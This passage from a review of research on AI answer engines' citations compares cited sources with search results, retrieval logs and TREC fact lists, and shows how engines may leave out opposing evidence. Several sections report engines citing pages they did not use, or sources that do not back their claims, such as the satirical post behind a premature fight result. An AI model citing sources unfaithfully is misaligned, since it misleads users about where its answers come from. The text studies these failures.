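The advantage would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.09. It would disappear if the unscored first-page links averaged about 0.67 while the unscored citations stayed at 0.5. That seems unlikely, since many of the unscored links lead to social platforms. Others lead to organisations such as the NFL. A score designed for news outlets may not suit these organisations, since the NFL's website, for example, may be the best source for its own fixtures.

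Missing ratings are a more serious weakness in the study by Aral and colleagues, who had ratings for only 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Rating the remaining domains could easily reverse their finding.

The part of the results page used for comparison matters most. Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with progressively longer stretches of the first page:

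| First-page links included | AI Overviews | First page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

(The averages for AI Overviews vary slightly because each row includes only queries with scored links on both sides.)

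The sources cited in AI Overviews are more credible than the whole page of results mainly because the links further down the page are less credible. For a user who would have opened only the first result, the overview's sources are no more credible and may be slightly less so. Aral and colleagues and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* used ordinary search results as their baseline. There are usually about ten of these, so their comparisons are closer to the fourth row than to the last.

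Even there, AI Overviews have a small advantage, so the choice of baseline does not fully explain the disagreement. The difference could also come from timing. Aral and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, Xu and colleagues started in March 2026, and Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews at some point between October and February. Applying MBFC ratings to the top ten results for both sets of queries on the same day would separate these explanations. Until then, the safest conclusion is that AI Overviews cite far fewer social media posts than the full results page contains, but are not clearly more credible than its top results.

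### When publishers keep their pages out

Publishers can cause some of the differences between cited sources and ordinary search results. A publisher can use Google-Extended in its website's robots.txt file to tell Google not to use the site's pages to train Gemini or support Gemini's answers. Google says this does not affect the site's ranking in ordinary search or prevent AI Overviews from using its pages.

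Gemini appears to obey publishers' blocks on Google-Extended. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* identifies 21 popular publishers that ordinary search and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries but Gemini never cited. All 21 block Google-Extended, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters, *Nature*, Wiley and ScienceDirect. If the three null trials in the five-trial example were available only on ScienceDirect and the two positive ones were on open websites, ScienceDirect's block alone could make Gemini's answer one-sided.

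Reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which may also help explain why Gemini's answers about politicians had the largest share of questionable sources.

AI Overviews also cited websites that block Google-Extended less often than ordinary search returned them, even though the block does not stop AI Overviews from using those pages. The researchers accounted for each website's popularity and type. They called the result surprising but could not establish a cause. Websites that block Google-Extended may differ in other ways, such as having paywalls or pages that are harder to summarise. Google's systems might also give the block more weight than its documentation suggests. Researchers could test whether the block itself has an effect by checking whether a website's citations change after it adds or removes the block while its search rankings stay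 the same.

Other publisher controls also affect the baseline. While Xu and colleagues were collecting data, a publisher that wanted to keep a page out of AI Overviews had to use general search settings. The "noindex" setting also removes the page from ordinary results, so a comparison would show no difference even if the page held important evidence. The "nosnippet" setting stops Google from showing an extract but can leave the page in the results. A comparison would then show the page as missing from the AI Overview, but not that the publisher had excluded it. Google's newer option for excluding a site from its generative features could make such omissions more common.

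Licences could have the opposite effect by giving an engine access to pages that its competitors can't use. Aral and colleagues and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* both recommend payments to publishers, but neither measured whether a licence changes what an engine cites. Ordinary search results would be a good baseline for testing this. If a publisher's share of citations rose after a deal while its share of ordinary results stayed level, the licence would be a plausible cause.

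### Whether the answers cover fewer topics

Different sources can contain the same information, so some researchers compare the text of answers and search results rather than their sources. Kirsten and colleagues tested AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity and two versions of GPT-4o on everyday, political, scientific and shopping queries. For each query, a language model listed the topics mentioned in any of the answers or in the extracts from Google's top ten results, then checked which topics each answer covered.

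Ordinary results covered 78% of the topics on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%, so citing different websites did not greatly reduce the number of topics covered. The lowest score came from a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search and usually did not. It covered 71% of the topics with hardly any sources by relying on what it had learned in training, but this failed for recent events. For example, a question about how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died produced the answer that he was alive.

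Ordinary search did better on vague questions, such as "what is an example of inequality?" Among the queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary results covered a median of 67% of the topics, compared with 55% for AI Overviews. A short answer may address only one of the interpretations that a list of ten links can cover.

Topic coverage is still a weak test of omission. In the five-trial example, the topic might be "results of clinical trials", which the one-sided answer would cover. The list of topics also comes from the answers and search extracts, so it can't include anything they all missed. Kirsten and colleagues used only the titles and extracts of the search results in their main analysis. When they used the full pages, ordinary search covered more topics, although some were less relevant to the question.

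Aral and colleagues measured variety instead of coverage. They converted each sentence or bullet point of an AI Overview, and each extract on the results page, into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how far apart these were on average. AI Overviews had less variety than the extracts in every category. This remained true after a model rewrote both sets of text in a uniform style, so the difference is not only due to an AI Overview having a single author. Lower variety could mean that an AI Overview left out evidence, but it could also occur because sentences in one answer build on each other, or because the answer left out irrelevant material that appears in search results.

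Kirsten and colleagues also collected 209 yes-or-no questions and labelled each response as yes, no or mixed. The AI systems gave a one-sided answer, a clear yes or no, 74% of the time. The top ten search results all had the same label for only 16% of the questions. The evidence didn't necessarily conflict for the other 84%, because "mixed" includes extracts that take no position, and one such extract alongside nine labelled yes breaks the agreement. Some of the questions also had a definite answer, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. An AI Overview answered no to that question, then yes five minutes later.

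In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots, opened by agreeing or disagreeing, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. An answer that opens by taking a side may still present the opposing case later.

### What a missing page proves

Google chooses and ranks its search results, and publishers compete for the top positions, so the results are not a neutral record of the evidence. Another search engine would choose differently. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's for 100 queries and found a rank-biased overlap of 0.14, lower than the overlap between Google's ordinary results and either AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21). Low overlap with Google's results therefore doesn't prove that an AI engine is omitting evidence.

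The five-trial example shows how overlap and evidence coverage can separate:

| Search results | Pages cited in the answer | Jaccard similarity | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on trials A and B | The same two papers | 1 | 40% |
| News reports on all five trials | The papers on all five trials | 0 | 100% |
| Papers on all five trials | Papers on trials A and B | 0.4 | 40% |

In the first row, the search results have the same gap as the answer, so comparing the two can't reveal it. In the second, the answer is complete even though the lists share no sources. The lack of overlap indicates missing evidence only in the third row, and a researcher has to read the uncited papers to know that.

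An answer may also cite a page without using its evidence. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

A baseline of ordinary search results is most useful for finding pages to investigate. If a relevant trial appears near the top of Google's results but neither the answer nor its cited pages mention it, the researcher has good evidence of an omission. The comparison can't show whether the engine's search missed the page or the engine retrieved it and left it out.

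## Logs of pages retrieved but not cited

Some answer engines return a log of retrieved pages with each answer. Researchers can use this log to check whether the search missed a relevant page or found one that the answer left out. The attribution gap is the number of pages retrieved but not cited.

Researchers have measured the gap between pages retrieved and pages cited much better than they have explained it. A large gap may mean that an engine dropped important evidence, or only that its search returned many useless pages.

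### The gap in 13,929 answers

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured the gap between pages retrieved and pages cited in 13,929 answers from AI Search Arena, the platform Yang also used. About 3,600 people had asked the questions in March and April 2025. The answers came from 11 models in three families: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini (versions 2.0 and 2.5) and Perplexity's Sonar. OpenAI and Google have released several generations of models since then.

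For each answer, the researchers counted the distinct pages in the search log and subtracted the number that the answer cited. They ignored numbered citations that pointed to nothing and links to pages outside the log. They treated every logged page as relevant because they assumed the companies had already filtered out irrelevant pages.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
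| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with an empty log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

A third of Gemini's answers had no recorded searches, so they automatically had a gap of zero, which counts as a perfect score.

The 92% figure for Gemini probably overstates how often it gave no sources. Strauss and colleagues counted only references in the text of an answer, but *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that Gemini's developer API supplies its sources as separate data. Yang's averages of 1.8 links per answer for OpenAI, 4.7 for Google and 9.3 for Perplexity are close to the table's medians for logged pages, but not to those for cited pages. The two studies may have used different names for the same list of sources. If so, the gap between logged and cited pages for Gemini and Sonar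 is the number of listed sources without a reference in the text, which resembles the "silent citations" that Zhen and colleagues counted on Chinese engines.

### The two-stage model

A simple average would mix answers with no gap and answers with a large one. Strauss and colleagues therefore used a hurdle model, which splits the expected gap into two parts:

expected gap = P(gap > 0) × E(gap | gap > 0)

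P(gap > 0) is the probability that an answer leaves at least one logged page uncited. E(gap | gap > 0) is the average number of uncited pages in the answers that have any. The full model gives the probability that answer i has a gap of y pages:

P(Yᵢ = 0) = πᵢ

P(Yᵢ = y) = (1 − πᵢ) × f(y; λᵢ, α) / (1 − f(0; λᵢ, α)), for y ≥ 1

πᵢ is the probability of no gap, and f is the negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts that vary widely, with average λᵢ and extra spread controlled by α. Dividing by 1 − f(0; λᵢ, α) rescales f to exclude zero, because πᵢ already covers answers without a gap. The researchers estimated πᵢ from the model family, the topic and the length of the answer, and λᵢ from these and the number of pages in the log.

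| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a gap | 10.5% | 70.3% | 99.3% |
| Average gap when there is one | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Expected gap | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

(The middle row is the expected gap divided by the probability.)

For a typical question, Gemini and Sonar each leave about three retrieved pages uncited, but in different ways. Gemini often leaves no pages uncited, but when it does leave some out, it cites almost nothing. Sonar nearly always cites some of the pages it retrieves and leaves out others.

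"Typical" here means a current-affairs question with five logged pages and an answer of 2,089 characters. Sonar usually logged ten pages, so its median gap of five is a better guide to its usual behaviour. When there was a gap, each extra logged page raised the expected number of uncited pages by about 13%. Doubling the length of the answer lowered that number by about 11%.

The paper also misleadingly states that gaps are 76% larger for shopping questions than for other categories. The 76% matches the statistical model's estimate of how much higher the odds of having any gap are for shopping questions than for software questions (e^0.567 ≈ 1.76). The expected gap for shopping questions was 21% larger for Gemini (3.51 pages against 2.89) and slightly smaller for Sonar (3.66 against 3.72). For GPT-4o it was about twice as large, but still only 0.35 of a page against 0.17.

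### Citations gained per extra page

Because two models answered each question, Strauss and colleagues could also compare them directly. For each of the 11 models, they fitted this equation to the questions it had answered:

difference in citations = β₀ + β₁ × difference in logged pages + β₂ × difference in length + adjustments for topic and opponent

Strauss and colleagues interpret β₁ as the number of citations a model adds for each extra page it opens. It ranged from 0.19 for a version of Sonar Pro to 0.45 for a version of Sonar Reasoning Pro, and it varied more within each company's family of models than between families. They conclude that how much credit an engine gives depends on design choices, not technical limits.

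β₁ is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the highest values, 0.43, although the Gemini models cited nothing in 92% of their answers. The equation can produce this result because both sides measure differences from an opponent. For example, Gemini might log four pages and cite none on each of two questions, while its opponent logs six pages and cites three on the first question, then logs ten and cites five on the second.

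| | Difference in logged pages | Difference in citations |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Question 2 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

The difference in citations rises by two when the difference in pages rises by four, so β₁ is 0.5. The whole increase in the citation difference comes from the opponent's citations. The range from 0.19 to 0.45 therefore reflects the behaviour of each model's opponents as well as its own.

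### Why GPT-4o's gap is so small

Strauss and colleagues think GPT-4o's expected gap of 0.18 more likely reflects logs that OpenAI had trimmed to little besides the cited pages than a model that cites nearly every page it reads. Their main evidence is that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log, although the model could have memorized those addresses in training. A limited check of OpenAI's search in its ordinary user interface also showed far more website visits than the logs did.

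Later data from OpenAI's API supports their suspicion that the 2025 logs were incomplete. *What Drives AI Citations?* sent 651 commercial questions to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, which consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. When Jiang and colleagues sent 80 questions to GPT-5.5 through the API, the logs averaged 25.7 entries and the answers 5.4 citations. This isn't proof, because newer models may search more than GPT-4o did. But the gap between pages logged and pages cited rose from about zero to more than 20, which is hard to explain by changes in the models alone.

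Trimming the logs matters more for studying omission than for most other uses. If a company deletes the uncited pages from a log, an engine that retrieved opposing studies but cited none of them would appear to have cited everything it found.

### What ChatGPT's own traces show

Jiang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reading underlying traces they collected from the ChatGPT website between March and July 2026. These traces record the search results as well as the final references.

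| ChatGPT setting | Questions | Main candidate pages per run | Cited pages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Instant | 32 | 39.38 | 5.91 |
| 5.3 Instant | 80 | 18.74 | 5.55 |
| 5.4 Thinking | 30 | 73.51 | 7.81 |
| 5.5 Instant | 80 | 23.47 | 6.53 |

The number of candidate pages varies about fourfold across settings, but the number of cited pages stays between five and eight. Settings that searched more therefore had many more uncited pages and only slightly more citations, although the settings with 30 and 32 questions are not closely comparable with the others.

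ChatGPT can attach supporting pages to a reference. Jiang and colleagues counted these pages as cited whenever ChatGPT selected the reference, even if it did not display their addresses separately. The 6.53 cited pages can therefore include supporting pages that are not among the 23.47 main candidates. A 5.5 Instant run thus left at least 16.94 main candidates uncited on average (23.47 − 6.53), and a user may have seen fewer links than the count of cited pages suggests.

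Repeating a question considerably changed which candidate pages ChatGPT retrieved. Between two runs of the same question on 5.5 Instant, the candidate pages had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.292, which means two lists of 23 pages would share only about ten. Over 20 runs, ChatGPT retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question, and 44.5% of them appeared only once. The websites varied less, with a similarity of 0.402, so ChatGPT often found a different page on the same site. The final citations also vary. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, two API runs on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages. AI Overviews also change between runs, though less.

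This variation makes a single missing citation hard to interpret. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, divides the probability of a citation into two factors:

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited | retrieved)

He calls the first factor exposure, which also covers later steps such as whether the page reached the model. Suppose an engine cites each of two pages in 10% of its runs. It might retrieve the first page in every run but cite it in only one run in ten, and retrieve the second in only one run in ten but cite it every time it does. The citation counts would be the same, but logs of retrieved pages would show the difference. Only the first page raises a question about how the engine selects evidence, because the engine keeps retrieving it, usually without citing it.

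### Which candidates get cited

Jiang and colleagues tested how well several features of candidate pages predicted citation. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen cited page scores higher on a feature than a randomly chosen uncited one. A feature that predicts no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| Feature of the page (5.5 Instant) | AUC |
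|---|---|
| How often it appeared in the other 19 runs | 0.651 |
| Length of its snippet | 0.625 |
| Position in the search results | 0.623 |
| How recent it was | 0.535 |

All four are weak predictors, and the result for recency could be due to chance. Snippets were at least 500 characters long for 16.9% of cited pages and 1.9% of uncited ones. A long snippet may give the model enough text to write from. If so, a trial whose publisher makes only a short extract available could be less likely to be cited, regardless of its findings.

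Ranking had a stronger effect in the API data. GPT-5.4 nano cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Some of that difference comes from the order in which the model reads the pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* includes an experiment that gave the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited sources about equally often in every position.

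An engine that reads search results from the top can therefore leave out opposing evidence just because it ranks low. Neither study recorded which side of a dispute a page supported, so we don't know how often this happens.

### The API and Google as stand-ins

Collecting traces from the ChatGPT website is slow, so most researchers use the API or compare answers with Google results. Jiang and colleagues tested both alternatives by running each question 20 times on the website and 20 times through the API, and collecting up to five pages of Google results. They checked how many of the pages ChatGPT cited in any website run also appeared in the API runs, and how many appeared in the Google results.

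| Stand-in for 5.5 Instant | Cited pages found | Cited websites found |
|---|---|---|
| Google results | 6.4% | 22.8% |
| Pages cited through the API | 13.0% | 23.9% |
| All pages in the API's logs | 22.5% | 38.1% |
| Google results and API logs combined | 26.2% | 48.7% |

Even the combined list missed nearly three quarters of the cited pages. Jiang and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict ChatGPT's citations from the stand-ins. The model had an AUC of 0.779, but it could only rank pages that the stand-ins had found.

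The comparison slightly understates how well the API runs stand in for the website, because ChatGPT's candidates change so much between runs that another 20 runs on the website would also miss some of the original citations. A second batch of website runs would show how much of the shortfall comes from the API and how much from chance. In two of the researchers' website sessions, however, ChatGPT switched to a different model without notice after 14 and 16 runs.

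These results limit what we can infer about ordinary users from the gap Strauss and colleagues measured, since their data also came from APIs. The same applies to the rankings in *What Drives AI Citations?*. A difference between cited and uncited pages in an API log is a good reason to look for the same pattern in the product, but it doesn't establish that it exists there.

### Why an engine passes a page over

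In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why individual pages were not cited, in order to help website owners get cited. Their simulated engines left 43% of relevant pages uncited. They assembled 949 pairs, each containing a cited and an uncited page retrieved for the same query. A language model compared the two pages and classified the uncited one by the earliest problem it found.

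| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The engine can't read the page properly | 23.6% | Important facts are inside a JavaScript widget |
| The page lacks the information needed | 65.5% | A page on UK tax dates, for a question about US deadlines |
| The page presents the information badly | 5.4% | One relevant sentence follows three pages of background |
| None of these | 5.5% | The engine prefers Wikipedia for the same facts |

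Three people relabelled 100 of the pairs and agreed with the language model 84% of the time.

On this evidence, the engine was right to leave out most uncited pages. But the method would also classify opposing evidence as missing information, because the language model extracted the evidence for the answer from the cited page and looked for equivalent evidence on the uncited one. If the cited page reports that a treatment worked and the uncited page reports that it didn't, the uncited page has no equivalent evidence. It could then be counted in the 65.5%, along with the UK tax page. The categories explain why a page couldn't support the engine's answer, but not whether the engine should have given a different one.

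### Citing a page and using it

An engine can use a page without citing it, or cite a page it didn't use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer depended causally on the cited document. For example, a model may have learned from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state this, and then cite a document that supports it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and a check of whether the document supports the claim would not detect the problem. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes citation faithfulness as a critical assumption that remains unverified.

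Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. They gave a small open model five passages and a question, and recorded which passage it cited for each claim. They then copied four words from the claim into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

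On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved in 145 of 1,123 cases (13%), which Khan and Bhuyan describe as roughly one citation in seven being unfaithful. On questions based on web pages, it moved in only 2.9%. The added words must have caused the change, because without them the model would have repeated its original answer. But the experiment measures how many citations four planted words can move, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations point to unused pages. The planted words also partly state the claim, which gives the model some reason to cite the altered passage.

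Removing passages gives more direct evidence of what a model used. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an open model questions about long documents, each with 15 text passages or images. They then hid some of these items and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. Compared with hiding two random items, hiding the two that the model ranked highest when asked to cite its sources lowered the answer's log-probability by an extra 0.184 per word fragment. The extra drop was 0.368 for the two items that had mattered most when the researchers removed each one in turn. For single sentences, where they hid one item, the figures were closer (0.349 and 0.404).

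The model's citations were therefore informative but missed some of the material that shaped the answer as a whole. Outside researchers can't run this test on ChatGPT's website, because they can't remove one page from its search results and measure the probability that the model would give the same answer.

Researchers studying commercial engines have to infer a page's influence from its resemblance to the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* scores a cited page's influence from 0 to 1 by how often and how early the answer refers to it, how many paragraphs refer to it, and how closely the wording matches. ChatGPT cited 6.9 pages per question with an average influence of 0.27, compared with 16.4 pages and 0.06 for Perplexity. Part of this difference arises because an answer that cites more pages has less room for each. Researchers could also compare the wording of uncited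 pages in a log with the answer, but if two pages reported the same trial, both would resemble the answer and the comparison wouldn't show which one the engine had used.

### Three explanations for an uncited page

An uncited page may still have contributed to the answer. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* describes a study of 1.4 million prompts to ChatGPT 5.2 by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs found that ChatGPT cited about half of the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those from a dedicated Reddit source. Ahrefs concludes that ChatGPT uses Reddit extensively, without credit, to understand topics and gauge consensus. A low citation rate can't show that, because ChatGPT might retrieve the threads and ignore them.

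The overall citation rate also depends on what Ahrefs counted as retrieved. The averages from Jiang and colleagues imply that the same version of ChatGPT cited about 15% of main candidates, not half.

*What Drives AI Citations?* has better evidence of uncredited use. GPT-5.4 nano often ran a second search for companies it had found in the first round of results. A list of providers could determine which companies the engine looked up, even if the answer cited only the companies' own pages. Compared with other pages at the same rank, lists had about half the odds of being cited, and product comparisons had about a third. To prove that an answer used an uncited page, a researcher could look in the answer for a fact that appears on that page but on none of the cited pages, and that is too recent for the model to have learned in training.

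The engine may also have correctly discarded the page, for example because it was off-topic or a duplicate. Checking this requires someone to read both the page and the answer, which none of the large log studies did for every uncited page. Strauss and colleagues assumed that logged pages were relevant. This is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much credit publishers might be owed, but it tends to overstate how often engines fail to cite relevant pages.

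Finally, the page may contain good evidence against the answer. The engine may have ignored the page, or it may have used it without citing it, for example by softening "the treatment works" to "the treatment may work" because of a trial that found no effect. In the second case, the user doesn't learn why the wording is cautious.

The attribution gap does not distinguish among the three cases. A publisher would object most to uncredited use, but the main concern for a patient deciding on a treatment would be missing adverse evidence. An engine could eliminate the gap by listing every page it retrieved at the end of the answer, which would help the publisher but leave the patient with the same one-sided text.

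### A test for dropped adverse evidence

To test whether an engine drops opposing evidence, a researcher would record which side each retrieved page supports and compare how often the engine cites each side. In a hypothetical case, an engine retrieves ten pages of equal relevance and quality, six supporting a claim and four opposing it, and cites four of the ten.

There are 210 ways to choose four pages from ten. If the engine chose at random, the probability of citing k opposing pages would be:

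P(k) = C(4, k) × C(6, 4 − k) / C(10, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Tannenbaum used the same hypergeometric distribution to find how much overlap between engines would arise by chance.

| Opposing pages cited | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 80 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 90 | 42.9% |
| 3 | 24 | 11.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5% |

An even-handed engine would cite no opposing page in about one answer in 14, so a single one-sided answer is weak evidence of bias. A critic who checked enough answers from such an engine would find some that were one-sided.

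With 50 different questions of this kind, the test becomes much stronger. The average number of opposing citations per answer is 4 × 4/10 = 1.6, and the variance is:

4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (10 − 4)/(10 − 1) = 0.64

Over 50 questions, the researcher would expect 80 opposing citations, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.64) ≈ 5.7. If the engine made only 50, the total would be more than five standard deviations below 80, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. The engine would have cited 25% of the opposing pages (50 of 200) and 50% of the supporting ones (150 of 300). The test could miss a milder preference, since a total of 72 would be only 1.4 standard deviations below 80.

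The 50 questions have to be different. Running one question 50 times would show whether the engine's choice was stable, but a slow website or an unreadable page could affect every run in the same way. Even strong evidence about that one set of pages would tell the researcher very little about the engine's general behaviour.

Even with different questions, a difference in relevance could produce the same result. Suppose that two of the four opposing pages in each set of ten are about the wrong patients, and the engine correctly never cites them. It then chooses four of the remaining eight pages without favoring either side. Two of those eight oppose the claim, so the expected number of opposing citations is 4 × 2/8 = 1 per answer, or 50 over the whole test. A researcher who treated all ten pages as equally relevant would wrongly conclude that the engine selects against opposing pages.

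The error can also hide selection. If three of the six supporting pages were too poor to cite, an even-handed engine would choose from three supporting and four opposing pages and should produce about 114 opposing citations. A total of 80 would then look reassuring but be far too low.

Researchers could reduce this problem by having people rate each page's relevance and quality without knowing whether the engine cited it. If a page reports a study, raters could judge the methods with the results removed. Researchers could also compare pages with similar snippets and rankings, since both predict citation. However, adjusting for rank could remove part of the effect they are looking for. For example, if the engine added the word "benefits" to its search, opposing pages might rank lower as a result. Experiments that reverse a page's findings but keep everything else the same can avoid this difficulty.

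The researcher should also record whether the answer reports each page's findings, because citations alone don't show this. An answer might cite an opposing study only for the number of people with the disease, or it might describe the study's results fairly but cite a review article instead of the study itself.

Even a perfect version of this test covers only how the engine chooses among the pages its search returned. If the published evidence were evenly divided but the search returned nine supporting pages and one opposing page, an engine that chose four of them at random would leave out the opposing page 60% of the time. The test would correctly detect no bias in how the engine chose among those pages, but most users would receive a one-sided answer.

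## Answers compared with a complete set of the evidence

Researchers can measure evidence coverage by deciding in advance what a complete answer should contain, then counting how much of it is missing from the engine's answer. This method detects omissions whether the engine retrieved the evidence but didn't use it or never found it at all. A log of retrieved pages can reveal only the first kind of omission.

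A low score may occur because the engine left out something important or because the researcher's list includes things that a good answer doesn't need. Researchers have built these lists from facts, the references in expert surveys, and the trials in systematic reviews, and each kind of list has its own errors.

### Scoring answers against a list of facts

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared experiments run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first tested answers against lists of facts in 2003. Since 2024 it has used the method in its track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by a search. Research groups enter their own systems, so the results don't measure ChatGPT or AI Overviews. But every system that does its own searching uses the same fixed collection of documents, so researchers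 can tell what evidence was available.

TREC calls each fact a "nugget", which must be small enough for a person to decide whether an answer contains it (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *The Great Nugget Recall*). For 36 questions in 2024, NIST's assessors marked which documents were relevant, and GPT-4o drafted 30 facts from them. An assessor then spent about an hour per question adding, deleting and combining facts. For another 20 questions, the assessors wrote the whole list themselves, which took about two and a half hours per question. A fact was "vital" if a good answer had to include it and "okay" if it was useful but not essential. The assessor who had made the list then read each answer and marked every fact as supported, partly supported or not supported.

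One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. A sample answer said that they captured people and sold them to European traders, which earned it credit for a vital fact. It didn't mention that the people sold included war captives, criminals and debtors, or that the rulers' actions did lasting harm to Africa.

The assessors judged 45 runs, each consisting of one system's full set of answers. They found that 57.9% of the listed facts were missing from answers to the 36 questions and 62.9% from answers to the other 20. The 400-word limit on each answer doesn't alone explain the missing facts, because the average list for the 36 questions had 14.1 facts of about seven words each, or roughly 100 words in total.

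TREC's main score counts only the vital facts and gives no credit for partial support:

vital coverage = vital facts fully supported / vital facts on the list

In 2025, the track replaced short questions with requests of several sentences, which it calls narratives. One asked about the impact of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, show how an answer scored on five of the facts:

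| Fact | Importance | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Vital | Full |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Partial |
| Sport fosters social cohesion and community identity | Okay | Full |
| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | Okay | None |

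On these facts, vital coverage is 1/3, or 33%. Coverage of all five facts is 2/5, or 40%. If partial support earned half a point, vital coverage would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 67%. TREC also groups the facts into topics and counts a topic as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its facts. The five facts belong to four topics, because two of them concern business, and the answer covers two topics, or 50%. The same answer can therefore score from 33% to 67%, depending on the counting rule.

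### How much the list matters

The 2026 track used a new collection of more than 550 million documents and allowed answers of up to 1,024 words. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the range of official scores and the scores of the team's own seven runs.

| Year | Who made the list of facts | Who matched facts to answers | Narratives | Median vital coverage | Highest |
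|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A model, with editing by assessors | Assessors | 22 | 25% | 39% |
| 2026 | People, from intuition | A model | 17 | 72% | 89% |
| 2026 | People, from documents | A model | 25 | 49% | 73% |
| 2026 | A model, from documents | A model | 25 | 16% | 67% |

(The 2025 median comes from the published scores of 20 runs. In the third row, two narratives had no vital facts and counted as zero, so no run could score above 92%.)

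The last two rows cover the same 25 narratives. When a model wrote the list instead of people, the median score fell from 49% to 16%, but the highest score fell only from 73% to 67%. An omission rate therefore depends on the list as well as the system, and is hard to interpret without the list. The rise since 2025 is equally hard to interpret, because the documents, the length limit and the matching method all changed.

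The matching also introduces errors. On 36 questions in 2024, assessors judged 35.6% of facts fully supported, compared with 27.2% for GPT-4o on the same facts. In 2025, the automatic grader was more lenient than the assessors. The best run had vital coverage of 39% when assessors matched the facts and 48% when GPT-4.1 did.

Pradeep and colleagues tested whether a fully automatic process ranked systems as people did. They compared its rankings with rankings based on lists that people had edited, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.887 for whole runs but averaged only 0.490 for individual questions. A fully automatic score is therefore reasonable for comparing systems but poor for finding out what a particular answer omitted.

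### Where systems lose the facts

Fact lists can also help locate the step where an omission occurs. In part of the 2025 track, every group received the same list of search results, so differences between their answers came from how they selected and wrote up the material. When assessors did the matching, coverage of vital facts in this part ranged from 6% to 29%. Upadhyay and colleagues don't report how many vital facts the supplied passages contained, so we can't tell how close the best run came to the maximum possible.

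In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues at Yale (2026) measured both retrieval and answer writing. Their retrieved documents scored 0.910 against the list that people had made, but their answers had vital coverage of 0.461. This suggests that the system lost about half of the facts after finding them. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because the retrieval score also counts "okay" facts at half weight, and the writing system worked from a slightly different set of documents.

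The writing system extracted claims from the documents, turned each one into a sentence, and combined selected sentences until the answer neared the length limit. The submitted answers averaged 996 words. In development tests on older questions, removing links that didn't support their sentences raised the system's citation precision from 0.725 to 0.926. Its answers fully supported only 36.3% of the vital facts. A version that used the official list of facts reached 48.1%, so better selection would have closed only part of the gap.

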